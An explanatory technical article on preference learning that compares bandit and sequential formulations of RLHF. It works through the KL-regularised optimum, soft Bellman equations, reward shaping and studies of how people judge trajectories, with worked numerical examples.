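# When a whole trajectory can be treated as one action in preference learning

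## What does it mean to treat a whole trajectory as one action?

Preference learning is a family of methods that train machine-learning models from people's judgements about which of several outputs is better. It suits tasks such as summarising an article or drawing a picture on request, where people can recognise a good result but cannot write a formula for one. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers have applied it to chatbots, image generators and agents (language models that use tools to carry out tasks).

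People usually judge a model's finished output, but the model makes many smaller choices to produce it. A language model might write an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing them one at a time. A diffusion model might make an image in 50 denoising steps, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. An agent repairing a program might take 20 turns, each a complete message or tool call followed by a reply from its environment, such as the output of a test. Treating the whole trajectory as one action means ignoring these smaller choices during training and counting the answer, image or run as a single choice with a single score. Researchers call this the bandit formulation. The sequential formulation treats each token, denoising step or turn as a separate action.

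### States, actions and rewards

Both formulations use terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over actions. A state is the situation in which the policy chooses an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from a starting point to the end, and a reward is a number that scores an action or a trajectory. The sequential formulation describes a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule for moving between states. The three examples define these parts differently.

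| | 200-token answer | 50-step image | 20-turn agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and tokens so far | Caption, step number, current noisy image | Condition of the environment, which the agent sees only in part |
| Action | Next token | Next, slightly cleaner image | Next message or tool call |
| Next state | Old text plus the new token | The image just chosen | Depends on how the environment responds |
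| Single action in the bandit formulation | Complete answer | Finished image | Complete run |

The text column follows *From r to Q* (2024), where the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. These transitions are deterministic because the state and the model's choice fix what comes next. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats denoising transitions as deterministic, because the randomness of each step belongs to the policy and the sampled image becomes the next state. For agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead has the environment draw the next state from a probability distribution. The agent cannot see the state itself, so it must choose each action based on its past observations and actions.

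The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) separates ordinary preference fine-tuning from agent training by the horizon, the number of actions in an episode. The horizon is one in ordinary fine-tuning and longer in agent training. This distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a single turn may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which could also count as an action. A method that treats each turn as an action handles the run as a sequence of decisions but each message as a single choice, as in a bandit problem.

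The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected total future reward from that state under the policy. The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state. Advantages are one tool for credit assignment, which is the problem of finding the choices within a trajectory that caused its good or bad result.

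### From comparisons to a training objective

Comparisons have to become numbers before a reinforcement learning algorithm can use them. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into a probability, which is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if the reward of $y_w$ is one point higher, and about 88% if it is two points higher. Adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change the probability, because the difference stays the same. The formula uses one reward for each whole response, with no terms for individual tokens.

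Researchers fit a reward model $r_\theta$ by choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make people's expressed preferences most probable under this formula. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which presented OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues instead asked people to pick the best of four responses, after finding in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

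Training then searches for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses come from the policy $\pi$. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the starting model that the trained one should stay close to. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. If $\beta$ is zero, only the reward matters, while a large $\beta$ keeps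 the policy near its starting point.

Without that penalty, the policy can drift to outputs unlike any the reward model has scored. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) showed that light optimisation against a reward model improved summaries according to labelers, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Ziegler and colleagues had another reason for the penalty in tasks where the model continued a passage in a given style. They asked labelers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

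### One short sentence in both formulations

Suppose a user asks about yesterday's weather and the model answers "It rained." We count this as three tokens, with the full stop ending the answer. The reward model scores the answer 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Policy | Reference policy | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
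| "rained" | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| "." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.000 |
| Whole answer | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.931 |

The bandit formulation uses only the bottom row. Given a prompt, the policy picks one answer from all possible answers, receives a score, and the episode ends. The sequential formulation uses the three rows above it. The reward model's score is added at the last token, and the penalty applies wherever the two policies assign different probabilities. The totals match because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is a sum over tokens. This equality is exact for text, and the proof that the two formulations can share a solution relies on it.

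The bandit and sequential formulations differ once an algorithm estimates values. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the policy's answers to this prompt earn 0.6 on average, those that begin with "It" earn 0.7, and those that begin with "It rained" earn 1.0. In the bandit formulation the prompt is the only state, so the answer "It rained." has a single advantage of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, which applies to every token. The sequential formulation divides the same 0.4 among the tokens: 0.1 for "It", 0.3 for "rained" and nothing for the full stop. This is more informative if the intermediate values are right, but the algorithm has to estimate them from the scores of finished answers.

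Treating a whole trajectory as one action also makes the set of possible actions much larger. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) calculates that a 20-token sentence over a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{94}$ outputs. By the same arithmetic, a 200-token answer is one action out of roughly $10^{940}$, whereas the sequential formulation has 200 choices, each among 50,000 tokens. A pretrained policy makes the larger space more manageable because it puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, as *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out.

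### What is judged, what has a probability and what gets credit

Calling a method "bandit" or "sequential" can blur three separate design choices. The first is the unit judged, which is whatever the person or reward model scores. The second is the unit of probability, which is the piece of output whose probability the algorithm uses to update the policy. The third is the unit of credit, which is the piece that receives its own estimate of how much it helped. A method can treat the whole trajectory as the unit for one of these choices and a single step as the unit for another.

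RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, is the standard mixed case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the reward model scores only entire summaries, but each PPO time step is one token. For every token, PPO divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the slightly older policy that generated the text, and it clips this ratio to discourage large updates. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each partial summary, so each token gets its own advantage.

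Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action throughout their method. It builds on REINFORCE, an older algorithm that raises or lowers the log-probability of an action in proportion to its reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The method doesn't use a network to estimate the value of a partial response.

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the method from the 2023 diffusion paper, computes a probability for each denoising step but assigns credit to the trajectory as a whole. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives its gradient, which adds up the log-probabilities of the individual steps and multiplies each by the final image's reward.

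| Method | Unit judged | Unit of probability | Unit of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on whole responses | Response | Response | Response |
| RLHF with PPO | Response | Token | Token |
| DDPO | Finished image | Denoising step | Whole denoising chain |

The simplest algorithms, such as plain REINFORCE, make the same update whether they treat a response as one action or each token as a separate action. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so multiplying the sum by a reward is the same as multiplying each term by it. The updates can differ when an algorithm clips the ratio of new to old probability. If the policy has raised the probability of each of 200 tokens by 1%, every token's ratio is 1.01, well below a typical limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3. At that limit, clipping the whole response would block an update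 that clipping each token would allow.

### From translation to InstructGPT

The bandit formulation entered language generation through machine translation. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) takes the name from the gambler who pulls the arm of one slot machine, a "one-armed bandit", and never learns what the others would have paid. Its system likewise produced one translation and received one score, with no correct translation to learn from. The researchers simulated this feedback by computing BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and revealing only the score. Learning from these scores improved a system trained on text from a different domain from 0.258 to 0.271 BLEU, compared with 0.285 for a system trained on text from the target domain. The researchers distinguished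 their model from earlier reinforcement learning work on language, which had computed actions and rewards along a sequence of states.

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and described the earlier approach as reinforcement learning in "one-state Markov decision processes". It also allowed feedback to be a preference between two translations. In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues used one score per translation, but their policy chose one word at a time, and a second network estimated the value of each partial translation. They reported that another design, which estimated the value of every possible next word, gave no reasonable results. They attributed this partly to how hard it is to assign credit when the only reward arrives at the end.

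*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used human judges instead of simulated ones. University students judged 800 translations, some on a five-point scale and some in pairs, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. The ratings were easier to learn from than the preferences, but pairwise comparison still became the norm.

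A second line of work came from games and simulated robots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of behaviour, but the reward function scored single steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards, fitting the reward function can assign reward to the steps that recur in preferred trajectories. A reward model that gives one number per response cannot distribute reward among steps in this way.

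Ziegler and colleagues based their method of learning a reward from human choices on the control work, but their reward model scored complete continuations. They trained the policy with PPO, and the summarisation work of 2020 did the same with both. In 2022 the InstructGPT researchers used the word "bandit" again, writing that "the environment is a bandit environment". It presents a customer's prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. In the same paragraph they added a KL penalty at each token and a value function, so the algorithm was sequential even though the environment was accurately described as a bandit.

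Two years later, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the RLHF algorithm should also treat a whole response as one action, because the reward model scores only complete responses and each chosen token fully determines the next state, which is just the text so far plus that token.

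## When do the bandit and sequential formulations have the same solution?

For text generation, the bandit and sequential formulations have the same optimal policy if training maximises reward minus a KL penalty and several other conditions hold. The proof solves the problem twice, once by choosing among complete responses and once by choosing one token at a time, and reaches the same distribution both times. Each condition is needed at a particular step, so the proof also shows which step fails without it.

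### Splitting the probability and the penalty

A language model builds the probability of a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ from its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid s_t), \qquad s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The last token marks the end of the response. The next-token probabilities sum to one at every step, which makes the probabilities of all complete responses sum to one as well, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the policy and the reference policy, then averaging over the policy's responses, splits the KL divergence in the same way:

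$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. The partial responses $s_t$ on the right-hand side come from the policy being trained, so the divergence doesn't depend on how the two models would continue a text that this policy never generates.

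The rule applies to a penalty summed over tokens, but some methods penalise the average instead. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses the average and warns that the whole-response solution is then only a simplified guide. A total log-ratio of 2 averages 0.2 per token in a ten-token answer but 0.01 in a 200-token answer, so averaging penalises the same total departure from the reference policy less in longer answers.

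### Choosing among complete responses

For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's responses. Consider the distribution

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward and substituting the result into the objective gives

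$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Any other policy's objective value is lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The formula reweights the reference policy. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7, but a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Distributions of this form are widely used in statistics and physics, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) calls them residual energy-based models.

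Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each either A or B. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each at both steps, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.25 | 1.847 | 0.534 |
| AB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.072 |
| BA | 1 | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.197 |
| BB | 1 | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.197 |

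The fourth column adds up to $Z = 3.456$, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column.

### Choosing one token at a time

The sequential solution works backwards from the end. When only the last token is missing, the choice is a small bandit problem with one arm per token, and the formula above already solves it. The best achievable objective from that state is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normalising constant. This number becomes the value of the state. The choice of the token before is then another small bandit problem, whose payoff is the token's own reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Repeating the argument back to the prompt gives the soft Bellman equations:

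$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s')$$

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, and $V^*$ is zero once the response has ended. Unlike ordinary values, these subtract future KL penalties and are calculated as if every later choice is optimal. They are "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum, which approaches the largest $Q^*$ as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) describes this limit.

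In the example, the reward arrives with the second token. After a first A, the value is $\log(0.5e^2 + 0.5e^0) = 1.434$, and the optimal policy writes a second A with probability 0.881. After a first B, both continuations earn 1, so the value is 1 and the policy writes each token with probability 0.5. At the start, the policy writes A with probability $e^{1.434}/(e^{1.434} + e^{1}) = 0.607$. The probability of AA is the product of 0.607 and 0.881, which is 0.534 when computed from the unrounded factors and matches the table.

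A method that used ordinary averages instead of soft values would choose either first token with equal probability, because the reference policy gets an average reward of 1 after each, and would write AA only 44% of the time. The soft value of A is higher because the policy can favour AA once it has written A. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example where the difference matters more. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The other gives 1 on a path that the reference policy takes 5% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is only 0.05. As the penalty weakens, a method that uses averages settles on the first branch and gets 0.1, while the optimal policy takes the second branch and gets 1.

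### Why the sum telescopes

The agreement in the example is no accident of its numbers. Substituting the first Bellman equation into the third and taking logarithms gives an identity that *From r to Q* uses to connect the two formulations:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage of the token. For the first A in AA, the left side is $\log(0.607/0.5) = 0.194$ and the right side is $0 + 1.434 - 1.240$. For the second A, the left side is $\log(0.881/0.5) = 0.566$ and the right side is $2 + 0 - 1.434$. Adding the two equations cancels the value after the first A (1.434).

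The same thing happens at every intermediate state of a longer response. Only the values at the two ends survive, and the one at the end is zero:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

Rearranging gives $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - V^*(x))/\beta}$, which is the bandit solution with $V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$. In the example, $\log 3.456 = 1.240$. The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through each complete response's total. Moving reward from the last token to earlier ones therefore changes the intermediate values but not the policy, as long as those totals stay the same.

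### What the proof needs

**Deterministic transitions.** The first Bellman equation uses the value of one particular next state. If the environment draws that state at random, the equation needs an average over possible next states, and the values no longer cancel along each trajectory (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024, *Exploratory Preference Optimization*). The product of the policy's action probabilities also no longer equals the trajectory's probability (*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, 2025), so the bandit formula would shift probability towards lucky outcomes that the policy cannot choose. The learner need not know the transition rule in advance, since Xie and colleagues' results cover unknown deterministic rules.

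One condition for the two formulations to have the same solution is that no outside information arrives midway. A model writing an answer meets this condition because the only new thing it sees is its own text. An agent, however, might ask which of two files contains a bug, with each reply equally likely. If it chose its edit before the reply, it would change the right file half the time, whereas a policy that reads the reply can be right every time. To match that policy, the single action of the bandit formulation would have to be a plan with a branch for every possible reply, rather than a finished transcript.

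The equivalence assumes **no discounting**. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below one for each step of delay. The identity then contains $\gamma V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$, and summing it leaves a remainder of $-(1-\gamma)V^*$ at each intermediate state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the sequential solution gives AA a probability of 0.525 instead of 0.534. Multiplying the rewards in the bandit formula by 0.9 gives 0.505, which doesn't match either.

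Discounting is another way of violating the first condition. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that discounting by $\gamma$ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ after each action, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) treats discounting the same way. This is seldom a problem for language models because preference training usually sets $\gamma$ to 1. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) always uses $\gamma = 1$ for language models and notes that penalising each state then equals penalising the full trajectory.

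**The starting state must be fixed.** Prompts can vary at random across a dataset, but the solution applies to one prompt at a time because $V^*(x)$ is constant only for a given $x$. Suppose a second prompt is as common as the one in the example, but all its responses earn zero reward, so its $Z$ is 1. If the formula treated prompt and response together as one action, it would raise the first prompt's share from 50% to 78%, even though the model doesn't control what users ask. Comparing responses to different prompts causes a related problem, because the difference between their log-ratios then includes the difference between the two prompts' $V^*$ values.

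**A policy class that contains the optimum.** A model's policy class is the set of policies it can represent with some setting of its parameters. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that this class includes $\pi^*$. Suppose the model in the example had to choose its second token without seeing the first. Its best policy would write AA with probability 0.498 and reach an objective of 1.152, compared with 1.240 for $\pi^*$. The same policy in the class would still be best under both formulations, because they give every policy the same score. But the formula for $\pi^*$ and the state-by-state solution of the Bellman equations would both give a policy that the model cannot represent.

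This condition may be hard to meet even for a modern language model, which conditions on its whole prefix. The optimal probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all possible continuations, so it may be hard to compute even when the reward is simple. For example, checking a finished Sudoku grid takes moments, but the right probability for its first digit depends on every way of completing the grid. Dai and Du make the general point that a score for a whole object can be simpler to represent than a chain of conditional probabilities, though sampling from the score takes much more computation.

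### When many strings count as one action

An agent may be able to write the same command in several ways. For instance, a JSON object and a function call can run the same database query. Treating them as one action requires further justification, which Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) provide in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. A harness is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that presents a task to a model and executes what it writes. They group all complete strings that make the harness execute the same operation with the same arguments, and define an action's probability as the sum of its strings' probabilities.

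The chain rule applies again, this time to groups and strings. Write $p$ for the policy's distribution over strings and $\rho$ for the reference policy's, with $p_A$ and $\rho_A$ for the matching distributions over actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho) = \mathrm{KL}(p_A\,\|\,\rho_A) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_A}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid a)\big)\big]$$

The second term measures how far the policy's choice of wording for a given action differs from the reference policy's. If every string in a group leads to the same reward, transition probabilities and discount, changing the wording increases the penalty without increasing the return. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference policy's proportions within each group, the second term is zero, and the problem over strings reduces exactly to a problem over actions.

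Suppose the reference policy writes a query as JSON with probability 0.3, writes it as a function call with probability 0.1, and otherwise does something else. Either form of the query has a reward of 1, the alternative has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy raises the query's total probability from 0.4 to 0.644 and keeps the three-to-one ratio between its two forms. If a length penalty gave the shorter form a higher reward, the ratio would change, and the two strings would no longer count as one action.

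Mu and colleagues add several requirements that are easy to overlook in practice:

- The probability of a string must include the probability of stopping where it stops.
- Strings that the harness cannot parse must lead to a defined failure or recovery action, since discarding them changes the policy.
- If the harness calls the model again to retry or to check its work, that call is a new decision and cannot be folded into the old one.
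- Rewards for individual tokens, or discounts that depend on a string's length, require the full token-level model.

A complete message or tool call can meet these conditions even when the run that contains it cannot. The reduction still holds if what happens after the message is random, as long as the probabilities are the same for every string in the group.

### The same optimum can be hard to reach

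The two formulations have the same optimal policy, but this doesn't determine how quickly or reliably training finds it. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) mainly studies mathematics prompts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy answers such a prompt correctly once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula gives an optimal policy that is right 96% of the time. But a batch of 100 answers from the reference policy contains no correct answer about 90% of the time. When that happens, an algorithm that learns only from the batch's scores has no correct answer to reinforce in either formulation.

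Xie and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur even with one step and two possible actions, where the two formulations are identical. Credit assignment cannot be the cause in this case because there is only one step. They study an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The online version repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy. If the reference policy gives very little probability to the better action, the algorithm may never try it. For some reference policies, with constant probability, every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 below the best objective value for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$.

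Mu and colleagues found a different gap between an optimum and a trained model. After training the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on small web tasks, they reversed the order of the fields in which the harness described each page. The optimal decisions stayed the same, but the model changed its preferred action in 52% of states and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. When they instead presented the menu of actions as a list, the success rate barely changed, at 86.0%. The experiment did not compare bandit with sequential training, but it shows that a trained model can behave very differently on two problems that have the same optimum.

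Zhou and colleagues compared training methods on a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary pretraining teaches the model to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that succeeds one time in five when there are five paths. REINFORCE never did better than this shortcut, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero because it lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected paths. Their own method, Q♯, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network to estimate the soft value of each next token. It came close to perfect accuracy, as did an earlier method guided by ordinary average rewards under the reference policy, although these do not generally lead to the optimal policy.

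## What does a preference between two complete trajectories reveal?

A preference between two complete trajectories is evidence about which one has the higher total reward, but it gives no direct evidence about how either total is divided among the steps. Training can find the optimal policy without this division, but credit assignment depends on it.

### One difference, many divisions

Suppose a model answers an algebra question in three steps: it sets up an equation, solves it and states the result. In another response to the same prompt, it sets up the same equation, guesses the solution and states the result. Many people compare the two responses, and 88% prefer the one that solves the equation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preferred response's total reward is about two points higher. Every row of this table is consistent with that difference.

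| | Set up | Solve | State result after solving | Guess | State result after guessing | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Reward only the last step | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Reward the setup heavily | 5 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 3 and 1 |

The setup can have any reward, because both responses include the setup. A single person's label is even weaker evidence, because it shows only which response that person chose, not how far apart the total rewards are.

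### Potential-based reward shaping

More comparisons narrow the possibilities, but even an unlimited number leaves some ambiguity. Let $\Phi$ be a function that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for finished trajectories. Potential-based reward shaping replaces each step's reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, the added terms cancel at every intermediate state, and a complete trajectory's total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is its starting state. The totals of two trajectories with the same start change by the same amount, so the preference probability doesn't change. In the table, potentials of −1 after the setup, −2 after solving and 0 after guessing turn the top row into the middle one. The reward for solving becomes $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, and the reward for stating the result afterwards becomes $1 + 0 + 2 =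 3$.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward for steps that can actually occur. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories and choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Randomness in people's choices helps, because how often they disagree indicates how much the two trajectories differ in reward. If everyone always chose the better trajectory, the data would give only a ranking. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that expert demonstrations also determine rewards only up to shaping.

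In text, any two ways of dividing the same totals into rewards for each step differ only by shaping. Only one sequence of steps leads to each partial response, so its potential can be the difference between the rewards that the two divisions have assigned up to that point. The potential returns to zero at the end because both divisions give the complete response the same total.

Comparing shorter fragments reveals more than comparing complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues also proved that comparisons between fragments of every length, including single steps and empty fragments, determine the reward of every possible step. This holds only if people judge each fragment solely by the reward inside it.

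### Where stepwise credit comes from

A reward model trained on complete trajectories can still learn different rewards for different steps. It does so by generalising across examples, using built-in assumptions about what the steps have in common.

Suppose the model must give the same reward to every step of the same type, whatever came before. Stating the result then earns the same reward in both responses, so the two-point difference has to come from solving rather than guessing, which rules out the middle row of the table. If the reward can depend on everything written so far, the middle row fits as well as the others.

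A neural network usually falls between these extremes. It uses the same parameters for every example, so if guesses appear in many rejected responses whose other steps vary, it will tend to give guesses a low reward. But if responses with guesses usually also contain an apology, the network may penalise the apology, and the mistake wouldn't be visible in any single label. Comparing apologetic responses with and without a guess would help separate the two.

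### Do people add up rewards?

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that people judge each video clip, one or two seconds long, by its summed reward. With 700 human labels per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in simulated robotics. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 labels each, were mixed. Getting the same results with single frames instead of clips would have taken considerably more comparisons.

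These experiments showed that the summed-reward model was useful, but they did not compare it with another model of how people choose. One result, from the driving game Enduro, suggests that people also considered what would happen next. Labelers tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting agent outperformed one trained on the game's own score with a standard algorithm.

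Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment of behaviour by its regret, meaning how much expected reward its choices gave up compared with the best available ones. When transitions are deterministic, the regret of a segment $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

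Here $V^*$ is the ordinary value under the best policy, without a KL penalty. Suppose a van is ten moves from its destination and each move costs one point. Two moves towards the destination cost two points and leave the van eight moves away, so the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. Two moves in the opposite direction also cost two points but leave it twelve moves away, so the regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the one towards the destination 98% of the time.

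To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost one or two for each ordinary move, depending on the road surface. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

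| Model of preference | Prediction loss on held-out choices | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each average loss into a geometric mean probability. The regret model predicted choices better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted them well. The difference had a larger effect when the researchers used the preferences to learn rewards. The regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often with small training sets, though both models always did with large ones. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it led to worse behaviour than choosing moves at random.

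How people judge segments also depends on what they are shown and asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a similar game and found that displaying each segment's summed reward moved choices towards the summed-reward model, while displaying its regret moved them towards the regret model. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices fit summed reward significantly better than asking which path people preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly improve the fit to regret, with nine people in each group. Without special training or prompting, people's choices were already closer to the regret model.

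The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that the judge knows the best available choices. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who prefers that an agent move left because they wrongly believe that leaving the left edge of the grid will bring it back on the right, next to a treasure. A learning algorithm that uses the true layout and assumes that the person knows it will infer that the left edge itself is rewarding. Marklund and Van Roy instead model a judgement as the reward in the segment plus the judge's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. Fitting these two parts separately lets the algorithm recover the person's goal without adopting the mistaken belief.

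They also cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that people anticipate future reward, because the learned reward function rewarded behaviour that usually came before a high reward. This is weak evidence about people, because the original researchers reported the effect for 1,400 synthetic labels from a program that compared only the reward inside each clip. The Enduro result supports the point better.

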